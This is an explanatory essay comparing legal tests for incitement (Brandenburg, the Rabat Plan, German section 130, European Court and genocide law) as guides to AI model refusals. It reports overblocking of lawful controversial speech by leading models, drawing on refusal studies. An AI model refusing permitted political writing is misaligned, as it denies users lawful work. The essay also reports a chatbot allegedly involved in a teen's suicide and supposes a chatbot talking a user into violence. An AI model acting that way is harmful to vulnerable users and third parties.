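# Controversial speech and incitement in AI model outputs: can legal tests guide refusals?

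## What separates controversial speech from incitement, and who draws the line for a model?

Incitement is speech that urges others to commit violence, discrimination or another unlawful act. The law may punish it even if nobody acts on it. Courts have long argued about where incitement begins, and the makers of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face the same question. People ask these models to write political argument, satire, protest material and accounts of extremism, and the companies have to decide in advance which requests a model should refuse. A model can refuse openly or by writing something that avoids the request.

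Four requests about migrants from a single country who live in a hostel at the edge of a town illustrate the kinds of speech that need to be separated.

- Explain why many people in the town hate the migrants.
- Write an opinion piece arguing that the government should admit nobody else from that country and deport those already here.
- Write a social media post mocking the migrants as dirty and stupid.
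- Write a post telling readers to go to the hostel tonight and attack the people inside.

The explanation describes hatred only to help readers understand it. The opinion piece is advocacy, written to win readers' support for a change in the law. The mocking post is an insult, expressing contempt without calling for any action. Only the call to go to the hostel is incitement, because it urges readers to commit a crime against a specific target at a specific time.

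Vocabulary is a poor guide to these differences, since a call to attack can be polite. A good explanation may also contain more slurs than the other three texts combined, because it quotes the townspeople.

The opinion piece and the mocking post are also harder to classify than they look. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the subject, obliges states to ban the advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred where it amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. One lawyer could therefore argue that an article demanding deportation by nationality incites discrimination. Another would answer that the writer is asking parliament to legislate, which is what political speech is for. American courts would side with the second lawyer, since the Brandenburg test covers only advocacy directed to imminent lawless action and likely to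 produce it. The classification of the mocking post depends largely on when it appears. If a crowd has already gathered outside the hostel, a post calling the residents vermin may have the same effect as an order to attack.

### Three tiers of speech

The usual international reference point is the Rabat Plan of Action, which experts convened by the United Nations adopted in Morocco in October 2012, after workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago. It is a set of recommendations and has no binding force. The experts asked states to keep three types of expression apart:

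1. expression that constitutes a criminal offence;
2. expression that is no crime but may justify a civil suit or an administrative penalty;
3. expression that attracts no penalty at all but still raises concern about tolerance, civility and respect for the rights of others.

A United Nations Special Rapporteur had already drawn much the same distinction, citing direct and public incitement to genocide as an example of speech that states must prohibit.

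The call to attack the hostel belongs in the criminal tier. The opinion piece most likely belongs with speech that is lawful but troubling, as does much of what people call controversial speech. For refusals, lawful controversial speech means speech that many people find offensive or dangerous but that meets no legal test for incitement or another speech offence. The explanation hardly fits the scheme, since describing hatred is ordinary journalism or scholarship. The mocking post could fall into any of the three tiers, depending on the country and the circumstances. The Rabat experts found that many states treat incitement to hatred as a crime while some address it only through civil law, and that some states cover religious hatred while others cover only race and ethnicity.

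Definitions help separate controversial speech from incitement. The experts pointed legislators to those in the Camden Principles, prepared by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19. The Principles define "hatred" as "intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation" towards a group. "Advocacy" requires an intention to promote such hatred publicly, which is much narrower than the everyday sense of arguing for something. "Incitement" refers to statements about national, racial or religious groups that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against their members. Wanting fewer immigrants, or disliking those who have come, falls well short of this definition of hatred.

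OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) adds that the law should protect people from hostility, discrimination and violence, and should leave belief systems and institutions open to criticism. An essay attacking a religion's doctrines is therefore different from a post attacking its followers, even if both offend the same readers.

The best-known part of this framework, the six-part Rabat test (context, speaker, intent, content and form, extent, and likelihood of harm), covers little of it. The experts proposed the test for criminal offences only, and they wanted criminal penalties as a last resort. A model that applied it literally, refusing only speech the test would treat as criminal, would write the mocking post in most circumstances. A company may well want its model to decline that post anyway, but it would need some other reason. The High Commissioner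 also thought that identifying incitement depends so much on local conditions, history and political tension that an independent judiciary is vital, and no judge is involved when a chatbot receives a request.

### Where a line can be applied to a model

Several parties get a chance to stop the mocking post, and they work from different rules.

The broadest rule is the usage policy, which tells customers what they may do with a product. The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, forbids users to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior" or to promote discrimination based on protected characteristics. Its examples of these characteristics include gender, sexual orientation, caste and disability as well as race, religion and national origin, so the policy covers more groups than the Covenant's article on incitement does. Users who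 break these rules risk a warning, slower service or the loss of their account, but the policy by itself does not stop the model from writing anything.

Where a model draws the line depends first on its training. The company rewards the model for answering some requests and declining others, often using a written description of the intended behaviour as a guide. OpenAI's description is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some of its rules are fixed, while others are defaults that a user or a business customer can change. The company concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. It also concedes that a model has only the current interaction to go on and rarely knows the user's intent or what will happen to the text, a limit that better training will not remove. A court applying the Rabat test would ask about both the speaker's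 intent and what is likely to happen once the text is out.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the guidance under five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers (the businesses that build products on the models) direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

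Those businesses set their own limits through the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the user's message. They can use it to make a newspaper's research assistant quote slurs in full, or to keep a homework app from discussing migration at all. Anthropic suggests that companies building on Claude could go further and restrict their customers to a limited set of prompts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company also adds instructions to the system prompt during a conversation when it detects a likely violation, so that the model answers differently without cutting the user off.

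Separate models called content classifiers do the detecting. They score a prompt or an output against defined categories and trigger a block when the score exceeds a set threshold. Anthropic runs several at once, each for one kind of harm, and in a narrow set of cases they stop Claude from responding at all. Classifiers may not match the usage policy exactly, and Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation of the policy.

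The platform where someone publishes the text comes last. A social network has its own rules, and it can see the account, its followers, the replies and how fast a post spreads, none of which the model's developer can normally see. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) point out in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that the law may protect an utterance that a platform removes, while one research dataset labels it toxic and another does not, and that nobody involved has been inconsistent, because they were answering different questions.

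A text's likely destination seems to affect whether a model refuses to write it, even though the model cannot verify that destination. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), of the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight leading models. All except DeepSeek's were more willing to write abstract arguments about a topic than social media posts about it. The researchers suggest that requests resembling advocacy make the models more cautious. If so, the requested format is serving as a proxy for the text's audience and reach. It is a rough proxy because a student may want a sample post for a class on propaganda, and an agitator can paste an essay into a social network.

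Not every model comes with all these layers. Three of the eight (from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) are open-weight, which means anyone can download the model's parameters. A person who runs a copy on their own machine gets the trained behaviour and can write whatever instructions they choose. The download doesn't include the company's classifiers, and the company can't stop that person from using the copy by suspending an account.

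### Two kinds of error

Overblocking (a false positive) means refusing or blocking lawful speech, while underblocking (a false negative) means producing or letting through speech that should have been stopped.

The two definitions use different standards. The first is based on the law, and a private company is generally free to be stricter than the law, so saying that a model overblocks does not imply that its maker has breached a duty. A company that declines to write the mocking post where it is lawful has overblocked and may be content with that, but it would have a hard time defending a refusal to explain why the migrants are hated.

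Overblocking first harms the user, whether that is the reporter who wanted the explanation or the campaigner who wanted the opinion piece. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues worry more about its effect on everyone else. They argue that when hundreds of millions of people write and research with a handful of models, filtering out lawful viewpoints can entrench unstated limits on acceptable debate. They accept that companies have real reasons for safeguards, including incitement to violence. Underblocking does the user no harm and may be exactly what they wanted. It harms the people in the hostel, who took no part in the conversation and have no way to appeal.

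The evidence suggests that both errors can harm vulnerable groups. Berezin and colleagues note a tendency for detectors that analyse only the text to flag dialect and slurs that a group has reclaimed, and to miss abuse in coded language. A migrant who quotes the insults shouted at her may be flagged, while the neighbour who shouted them learns to avoid detection by hinting. OHCHR records that the Rabat experts saw the same pattern in the courts. They were concerned that real incitement goes unprosecuted while states use vague laws to persecute members of minorities, a combination they considered "pervasive".

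For any given classifier, a stricter threshold reduces underblocking but increases overblocking. A badly defined category can produce a lot of both, and moving the threshold does not fix that. Incentives probably matter too, because companies hear about underblocking from journalists and regulators, while users who get a needless refusal mostly rephrase the question or give up.

### Incitement and practical help

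Suppose a fifth user asks which of the hostel's doors is unlocked at night, or how to make a firebomb. The answer would give practical help to someone who may already have decided to act, but it would not persuade anyone. This harm differs from incitement, which tries to persuade an audience to act and may contain no useful information.

A refusal rule has to consider different things for instructions than for calls to attack. The danger of firebomb instructions depends mainly on whether they work and how much they add to what the user could easily find. The speaker's standing and the mood of the town hardly matter, so a flat ban on certain content works tolerably well. The words of a call to attack may be commonplace, and the danger depends mostly on who says them, to whom and when.

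The law does not fully separate encouraging a crime from providing practical help with one. In England and Wales, new offences of "encouraging or assisting" crime replaced the common-law offence of incitement in 2008. Even before that, in *R v Marlow* (1997), the Court of Appeal upheld the incitement conviction of a man who had written a book on growing cannabis and sold about 500 copies. The trial judge had told the jury to be sure that the book could encourage or persuade people to produce the drug. So a manual can amount to incitement if it also encourages the crime. The Rabat test touches on practical means too, since one of its considerations is whether the audience was able to act on the message.

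AI companies mix the categories to varying degrees. Anthropic's policy puts "incite", "facilitate" and "promote" in a single line about extremism but deals with weapons under a separate heading. OpenAI's moderation tool for businesses has an "illicit" category for advice or instructions on committing illicit acts, and an "illicit/violent" category for such content when it also refers to violence or procuring a weapon. A separate "violence" category covers depictions of death and injury. OpenAI also reports the tool's accuracy for threatening hate separately from its accuracy for violent illicit content.

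A safety test's single score for "violent extremism" doesn't show whether a model will write calls to violence. If ninety of the test's hundred prompts ask for weapons or targets and ten ask for calls to violence, a model can refuse the ninety, write all ten calls, and still score 90 percent.

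## What do the legal tests for incitement require?

The main legal tests for incitement differ most on what the speaker must have intended and how soon harm must be likely to follow. American courts punish a speaker for urging lawbreaking only if he meant it to happen almost immediately and it probably would. German courts can punish a speaker for stirring up hatred even when nobody was about to act. UN guidance falls between the two, and separate rules cover incitement to terrorism and genocide.

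### The American test

The American test grew out of a First World War prosecution. Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official, had sent drafted men a leaflet against conscription, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1919. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes admitted that the leaflet would have been lawful "in ordinary times", but he wrote that "the character of every act depends upon the circumstances", in a passage reprinted in Teaching American History's *Reading Packet 9.9* (2023). Holmes inferred Schenck's intent from the leaflet itself, reasoning that nobody would have sent it without wanting some effect, and the only effect he could imagine was that draftees would obstruct the draft.

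Holmes asked whether the words created a "clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress had a right to prevent. In a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), Justice William Douglas criticized judges for later using that test to jail dissenters whose threats were "often loud but always puny". By 1951, when the Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders in *Dennis v. United States*, it was asking whether the gravity of an evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified restricting speech. Under this version of the test, a harm as grave as revolution could justify a restriction even if it was very unlikely to happen.

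The rule in *Brandenburg* is much stricter. An Ohio court had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to bring about "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. A prosecutor has to prove intent, imminence and likelihood. Ohio's law required none of these, so someone could go to prison for teaching that violence was justified even if no listener was close to committing violence.

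Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court showed how short a time "imminent" allows. A sheriff and his deputies had just cleared antiwar demonstrators from a street when Gregory Hess, standing by the kerb, said loudly that they would "take the fucking street later" (or possibly "again"). The Court overturned his conviction for disorderly conduct. The majority held that, at worst, Hess had advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time". Two witnesses had also testified that he didn't seem to be addressing anyone in particular, so the majority concluded that he wasn't advocating any action in the normal sense.

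Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He argued that a loud remark to a crowd the police had just moved could easily be a call to go back into the street, and that the trial court had been free to disbelieve the two witnesses. The judges were interpreting the same sentence, but they disagreed about what "later" meant and whom Hess was talking to.

The Court gave even more protection to heated rhetoric in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982). White merchants in Port Gibson, Mississippi, had sued over a boycott by Black residents. Charles Evers, who helped lead the boycott for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had spoken of broken necks and warned that the sheriff could not protect boycott violators at night. The justices accepted that a passionate audience might have taken this as an invitation to violence, but they held that the speeches were protected. Evers had mostly appealed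 for unity and for the use of political and economic power. The trial judge had found no violence after the 1969 speeches, and nearly all the violence in 1966 came weeks or months after Evers's speech that April.

The opinion describes three ways in which Evers could have been liable for other people's violence:

- He had authorised, directed or ratified specific unlawful acts.
- His speeches were likely to incite lawless action, and such action followed within a reasonable period.
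- The speeches served as evidence that he had given other, specific instructions to commit violence.

The justices added that if violence had followed the strong language, there would have been "a substantial question" about his liability. This slightly complicates the test, because courts are supposed to judge likelihood as it stood at the moment of speaking, but they do so after they know what the audience did.

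The U.S. Supreme Court explained the intent requirement most fully in a case about threats, *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, imagining her death in some of them. The Court ranked four mental states from most to least culpable. A person acts with purpose if he wants a result, and with knowledge if he is practically certain it will follow. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial risk of harm, and negligent if he should have seen the risk but didn't.

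Recklessness is enough to convict someone of making threats, but for incitement the Court requires specific intent, "presumably equivalent to purpose or knowledge". Its reason was that incitement is often "a hair's-breadth away" from political protest and that earlier courts had failed to protect protesters.

The majority conceded that words can do the same harm when "a clueless speaker" has no idea how listeners will take them. The intent requirement therefore serves to protect lawful speech, which people will withhold if they fear an accidental conviction, rather than to identify dangerous speeches. That rationale applies awkwardly to a model. The Court acknowledged that the requirement lets some dangerous speakers go free because nobody can prove what they were thinking.

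### The Covenant and the six Rabat factors

Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits restrictions on expression only if the law provides for them and they are necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20(2) requires states to ban advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with a reservation to Article 20, because a full ban would have conflicted with *Brandenburg*.

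A ban under Article 20(2) must also satisfy Article 19(3). Lawyers usually split that requirement into legality, legitimacy and necessity, while the Rabat Plan of Action, which OHCHR published, calls it "legality, proportionality and necessity". Legality means that a law defines the restriction clearly and narrowly. Legitimacy means that the restriction serves one of the aims listed in Article 19(3). Necessity, the most demanding part, requires the state to show a pressing social need, choose the least intrusive measure that will work, and keep the penalty in proportion. A conviction can fail the three-part test even if the speaker was inciting violence, for instance because the statute was too vague.

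Article 20(2) is wider than the American rule because it covers incitement to discrimination and doesn't require violence or any other crime to be imminent. But it is also narrower, since it applies only to advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred. A speaker who tells a crowd to burn down a police station without advocating such hatred falls outside it. Smulders (2026), in *International law and the challenge of disinformation*, finds that international law lacks well-defined boundaries for either "incitement" or "hostility". The Camden definitions help clarify these terms, but they aren't binding.

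The Rabat test is the main attempt to make the article usable in court. Its six factors raise these questions:

1. Context: What was the social and political situation when the speaker made the statement and when it circulated? Did that situation make discrimination, hostility or violence against the group more likely?
2. Speaker: What is the speaker's position in society, and what standing does he or she have with this particular audience?
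3. Intent: Did the speaker mean to advocate hatred and to incite the audience against the group?
4. Content and form: How provocative and direct was the speech? What style and what kinds of argument did it use, and how did it balance them?
5. Extent: How public was the speech, how large was its audience, and how often and by what means did it circulate? Did the audience have the means to act?
6. Likelihood, including imminence: Was there a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action against the group, with a fairly direct causal link?

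The plan's intent requirement is close to that of American law. Negligence and recklessness are not enough, and neither is merely distributing or circulating material. The experts wanted courts to look at a "triangular relationship" between the speaker, the target group and the audience. On this view, someone who carelessly forwards a hateful post has not committed the offence, even if the post later helps to start a riot.

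The Rabat test is looser about timing than the American test. The name of its sixth factor includes imminence, and the Camden definition of incitement refers to an imminent risk, but the explanation of the factor mentions only reasonable probability and direct causation and sets no time limit. The test therefore seems to let courts punish a radio campaign that makes an attack probable within a few weeks. An American court would have great difficulty doing so under *Hess*.

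The factors also overlap. According to the plan, context bears on both intent and causation. The audience's ability to act is listed under extent, although it matters mainly for likelihood. A court that counted each factor separately would count some facts twice.

According to OHCHR's *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), the plan requires a statement to meet all six parts of the test before it amounts to a crime. The UN's guidance for its field offices, which the Carter Center quotes in its database of election standards, also requires "all of the criteria". The plan's own wording is less definite. It says only that experts proposed a six-part threshold test, then lists things for courts to consider. It is also unclear when a factor such as context has been "fulfilled". The most sensible reading is probably that every factor must point towards serious danger.

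Bodies that don't impose criminal penalties use the list more freely. OHCHR's *Threshold test on hate speech now available in 32 languages* recommends that social media companies use it to decide when to restrict a post. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions at Facebook's parent company, applied the six factors in 2021 when it considered Donald Trump's suspension. When a body weighs the factors together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. For example, if an anonymous account told an angry crowd which mosque to burn, a moderator weighing the factors would remove the post at once, even though the speaker's lack of standing could defeat a prosecution that had to prove every factor.

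### Germany and the European Court

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code criminalizes *Volksverhetzung*, roughly "incitement of the people". Its first subsection requires a prosecutor to prove three things.

The speech must target a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or an individual whom the speaker attacks for belonging to one of these. BUG's *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code* explains that the original text referred only to "segments of the population", and that an EU framework decision later required member states to cover attacks on individual members as well. "Section of the population" is a broad term that includes groups Article 20(2) leaves out.

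The speaker must also have incited hatred against that target, called for violent or arbitrary measures against it, or violated its members' human dignity by insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming the group. German courts take inciting hatred to mean deliberately acting on other people's feelings to produce a hostility that goes beyond rejection or contempt. Arbitrary measures need not be violent, so driving people out of the country because of their race could qualify.

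Finally, the speech must be suited to disturbing the public peace. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that a disturbance happened or was imminent, which is the biggest difference from *Brandenburg*. A German court can therefore convict someone over a pamphlet that people read at home, weeks apart.

The constitutional right to free expression narrows the offence. When a statement has several plausible meanings, a court must give good reasons for rejecting the lawful ones before it can convict. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court set aside convictions over a poster calling for the return of foreigners, because the slogan did not by itself deny them their human dignity. An opinion piece demanding the deportation of migrants from one country would therefore have a reasonable chance of being lawful in Germany, as long as it didn't also describe them as vermin.

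Other subsections of section 130 cover particular content. The best known punishes publicly approving, denying or playing down Nazi genocide in a manner suited to disturbing the peace. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* explains that the constitutional protection of opinion does not cover false factual claims of this kind. Conspiracy theories often mix false claims with value judgements, and in doubtful cases German law treats the mixture as protected opinion. Under the *German Criminal Code*, published by Gesetze im Internet, some section 130 offences can also extend to material from abroad that the public in Germany can access. Researchers have used section 130 to test whether language models can apply a legal definition.

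The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state that punished a speaker violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects expression, whereas the German courts try the speakers themselves. Its Grand Chamber summarised its approach to hatred and violence in *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015). Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, had told audiences in Switzerland that the Armenian genocide was "an international lie", and Swiss courts had convicted him of genocide denial.

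The Grand Chamber drew three considerations from its earlier cases. The first is whether the speaker made the statements against a tense political or social background. The second is whether the statements, fairly read in context, directly or indirectly call for violence or justify violence, hatred or intolerance. The third is how the speaker made them and how capable they were of leading to harm. For example, a poem with a small readership is less dangerous than a broadcast, and leaflets that activists put in school lockers reach teenagers who did not choose to read them.

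No single consideration is decisive, and the judges said that the earlier outcomes had depended on how the considerations interacted. They found, by ten votes to seven, that Switzerland had violated Perinçek's rights. He hadn't called for hatred or intolerance towards Armenians, and tensions over the question were not heightened in Switzerland. The close vote suggests that this kind of test leaves judges a lot of discretion.

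### Terrorism and genocide

The Council of Europe's 2005 Convention on the Prevention of Terrorism requires states to punish "public provocation to commit a terrorist offence". A person commits this offence by making a message available to the public with the intent to incite a terrorist offence, if doing so causes a danger that someone may commit one. The message doesn't have to advocate terrorism directly. A 2017 EU directive gives the glorification of terrorist acts as an example of indirect advocacy.

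A speaker who praises a bomber as a hero, hoping that others will copy the bomber, can commit the offence without asking anyone to do anything. Intent and danger separate that speaker from a historian or a tasteless comedian. The danger need not be imminent, so the offence is considerably wider than the *Brandenburg* rule.

Incitement to genocide covers less speech, but the speech doesn't have to be likely to succeed. UNHCR's *Special considerations for hate speech* notes that both the Genocide Convention and the statute of the International Criminal Court require punishment for "direct and public incitement to commit genocide". According to Smulders, it is the only speech offence that international criminal law currently recognises as a crime in its own right. The speaker must intend genocide, and commits the crime by making the appeal, whether or not anyone responds.

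The word "direct" was hardest to interpret in the Rwanda media case, *Nahimana and others*. The international tribunal for Rwanda tried two founders of the radio station RTLM and the editor of the newspaper *Kangura* for their part in the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi, and convicted all three in 2003. On appeal in 2007, the tribunal distinguished hate speech in general from a direct call to commit genocide, but accepted that a call can be direct without being explicit if the audience understands it. Judges therefore have to consider how Rwandan listeners in 1994 would have understood a particular phrase in Kinyarwanda, the national language.

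The appeal judges found that some of RTLM's broadcasts after April 6, 1994, when the mass killing began, were direct incitement to genocide, but they were not satisfied that the earlier ones were. In one broadcast from June, a presenter told listeners to recognise the enemy by his small nose and then break it. Much of the earlier material was hateful and may well have prepared people to kill, but that wasn't enough for this crime.

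### Speech that is dangerous without intent

A prosecutor has to be able to blame someone. People trying to prevent a massacre have a different problem, and Susan Benesch, an American legal scholar, devised the dangerous speech framework for them. She defines dangerous speech as any expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or take part in violence against members of another group. An analyst examines five elements:

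- the message, including whether it compares people to vermin or claims that they are plotting an attack;
- the audience, and whether fear or past grievances make it receptive;
- the social and historical context, such as earlier violence between the groups;
- the speaker's influence over the audience;
- the medium, including whether people trust it and whether they have other sources of news.

The five factors don't all have to be present. A rumour from an unknown source, for example, can be dangerous if frightened people are ready to believe it.

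The list does not include intent. A mother who warns her neighbours, sincerely but wrongly, that men from the next village are coming to kidnap children may get somebody killed. Her message could rank high as dangerous speech, but under the Rabat test she would have committed no crime. Benesch left intent out deliberately because she designed the framework to predict and prevent violence, often by answering a message or warning its audience, and not to guide censorship. Using it to decide what to censor would be a mistake without some further limit, because a good deal of accurate news reporting also increases the risk of violence.

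### One speech under three tests

Clarence Brandenburg's speech is a useful comparison, since the U.S. Supreme Court printed it in full. He had invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally at a farm, where twelve hooded figures, some with guns, burned a cross. He told them that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court went on suppressing white people, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken". He announced a march on Congress on the Fourth of July, with further marches in Florida and Mississippi. In a second filmed version, he left out the line about revenge and added that he personally believed Black people should be returned to Africa and Jews to Israel. A local station and a national network later broadcast parts of the film.

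An American lawyer would focus on the line about revenge, which is conditional and vague and gives no date. The only dated event is a march, which is lawful. Brandenburg didn't ask the armed men around him to do anything that night. The Court decided the case by striking down Ohio's statute, without applying each element of the test to the speech, but the speech plainly would not meet the imminence requirement.

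The result is closer under the Rabat test. The context is grave, since Klansmen were murdering civil rights workers in Mississippi in the summer of 1964. Brandenburg led the group he addressed. He had telephoned the reporter, which suggests that he wanted the hatred to reach the public, and television gave it a large audience. The content is mixed. Brandenburg hedged his speech, but people at the rally shouted slurs and talked of burying Black people. Likelihood is the weakest factor, because he named no victim and the revenge he mentioned seems to be aimed at the government. A court should probably acquit if all six factors are necessary, but a social media company that weighed them together would have good grounds for taking the film down.

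Suppose Brandenburg had given the same speech in Germany today, about Black and Jewish people living there. The line about revenge would matter less because it was aimed at the government, which isn't a section of the population. A German prosecutor would focus on the sentence about sending people away. Such a demand might be protected opinion on a poster, but it is much harder to read as a proposal about immigration law when it comes from a hooded man beside a burning cross, with armed followers. A court could well find that it incited hatred or called for arbitrary measures, and that the broadcast was suited to disturbing the public peace, so a conviction seems likely.

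The American and German tests therefore differ on which sentence is dangerous and on how soon anyone must be likely to act. If Brandenburg had pointed to a Black family's house across the field and told the armed men to burn it down at once, he would almost certainly have been guilty under all three tests.

### The tests compared

The table compares each test with the six legal factors. "Indirect" means that a factor can help to prove an element of the test but is not a separate element.

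| Test | Context | Speaker | Intent | Content and form | Extent | Likelihood and imminence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brandenburg* (US) | Indirect | Indirect | To produce imminent lawless action | Advocacy of force or lawbreaking; no protected group needed | Indirect | Lawless action both likely and imminent |
| Rabat, for a criminal offence | Required | Required | Required; recklessness is not enough | Advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred | Required | Reasonable probability of action; no fixed time limit |
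| Section 130(1) (Germany) | Indirect | Indirect | Required | Inciting hatred, calling for violent or arbitrary measures, or violating human dignity | Indirect | Suited to disturbing the public peace; no imminence |
| European Court, *Perinçek* | Weighed | Indirect | Indirect | Call for violence, or justification of violence, hatred or intolerance | Weighed | Capacity to cause harm; no imminence |
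| Public provocation to terrorism | Indirect | Indirect | To incite a terrorist offence | Direct or indirect advocacy | Message to the public | Danger of an offence; no imminence |
| Incitement to genocide | Indirect; helps show how the audience understood the words | Indirect | Genocidal intent | Direct appeal, which may be implicit | Public | None |
| Dangerous speech (not a legal test) | Weighed | Weighed | None | Weighed | Weighed, through audience and medium | Increased risk of violence; no imminence |

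## Do the legal factors still work when a model writes the words?

A court judging incitement has a finished speech, a known speaker and usually a record of how the audience reacted. It can also spend months hearing witnesses. A model has to decide within seconds, before anyone has published the text and often before it exists. It has the conversation so far, the system prompt and sometimes search results or notes saved from earlier chats.

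How well the six Rabat factors work when a model writes the words depends a lot on what the text is for. If a man asks for a post to put on his own account, he is the speaker, the model is his ghostwriter, and the audience is outside the conversation. If he spends the evening telling a chatbot how much he hates the migrants in the hostel, he is the audience for its replies. Agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, can publish posts that no human has read.

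### Context

A model usually has a fair amount of information from its training data about a country's history and old grievances. It has less about this week's events, and none about the crowd outside the hostel unless the user mentions it or a search finds a news report.

The shortage is worst just after a shocking event, when a call for revenge may be most dangerous. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue with Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The experiment ran 3 to 11 days after the shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Within a week of the shooting, half of the people in a national survey had heard claims that it was staged. The chatbot still reduced belief by about 7 points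 on a 100-point scale, but it relied less on facts, and more on urging caution, than chatbots had when debunking older theories. Urging caution is a sensible response to a rumour, but it doesn't help a model judge whether people will act on a call for revenge, which depends on how angry they are and where they are gathering.

The user can describe the situation, but an agitator has reason not to mention the crowd. A developer can supply the context more reliably, for example by adding a warning about riots in a particular city to the system prompt. People who follow the news then judge the situation, and the model only has to apply their judgement. But the warning affects every user in the city, including a reporter covering the riots.

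### Speaker

At least four parties could count as the speaker: the user who makes the request, the developer that trained the model, the company that deploys it in a product, and whoever posts the result.

When a model ghostwrites for a user, the user is the obvious choice of speaker, much as a politician answers for a speech that an aide wrote. But one factor in the Rabat Plan of Action is the speaker's standing with a particular audience, and a model can rarely tell a schoolboy from a militia leader. Users can claim any position, and making them prove it would end anonymous use, which some dissidents depend on.

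Readers respond to the account that publishes a post, including its name, history and followers. The junior staffer who requested the post may have no standing with those readers. A model has information about the account only if it is running the account or somebody has described it.

The deploying company's system prompt can sometimes fill this gap, for example by explaining that the model is drafting for a named candidate. A company that also instructs the model to rouse the candidate's supporters starts to look more like a campaign manager than a toolmaker. The developer is the least directly involved in any single post but has some influence over all of them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out that developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

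In a private conversation, the chatbot takes the speaker's place, and its standing is the trust the user puts in it. This trust is partly visible in the user's messages. For example, a user who writes that nobody else understands him may give the chatbot's next reply a lot of weight.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words to its user are anybody's speech. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, killed himself. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, the company argued that every claim had to fail because its output fell into no unprotected category of speech, such as incitement or obscenity.

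Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. She was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. According to Courthouse News, she said the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She wanted them to explain how a chatbot resembles media that courts already protect, not just say that it does. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University.

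The law professor Eric Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought Conway was plainly wrong, because speech is words strung together. He thought she could reasonably have asked who the speaker was, but suspected that the defendants preferred to avoid that question because a company that admits to being the speaker may also be liable for defamation. FIRE, a free speech organisation, argued in a brief that Conway had broken with an established First Amendment tradition, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that treating output as speech is better than letting the government decide what answers an AI may give.

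Others doubt that there is any speech to protect. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* relies on a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, who wrote that a language model's output "is not grounded in communicative intent". The parties in *Garcia* had settled by July 2026, so the case will not resolve the question.

The dispute over whether a model's output is speech probably matters little for ghostwritten text, because someone who publishes a post under his own name has spoken, whoever drafted it. The dispute matters a great deal for what a chatbot tells its user. If those words are speech, the First Amendment protects them unless they fall within an exception, and the exception for incitement requires specific intent. The user is only the listener, the developer didn't intend an attack, and no court has found that a program can intend one. A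 chatbot could therefore talk a user into violence without anyone having committed incitement under American law.

This helps to explain why plaintiffs turn to negligence and product liability. Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than from the ideas expressed in it. Goldman objects that nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is strongest for incitement, because the alleged defect would be the chatbot's words urging violence, whereas an age check is separate from what the chatbot says.

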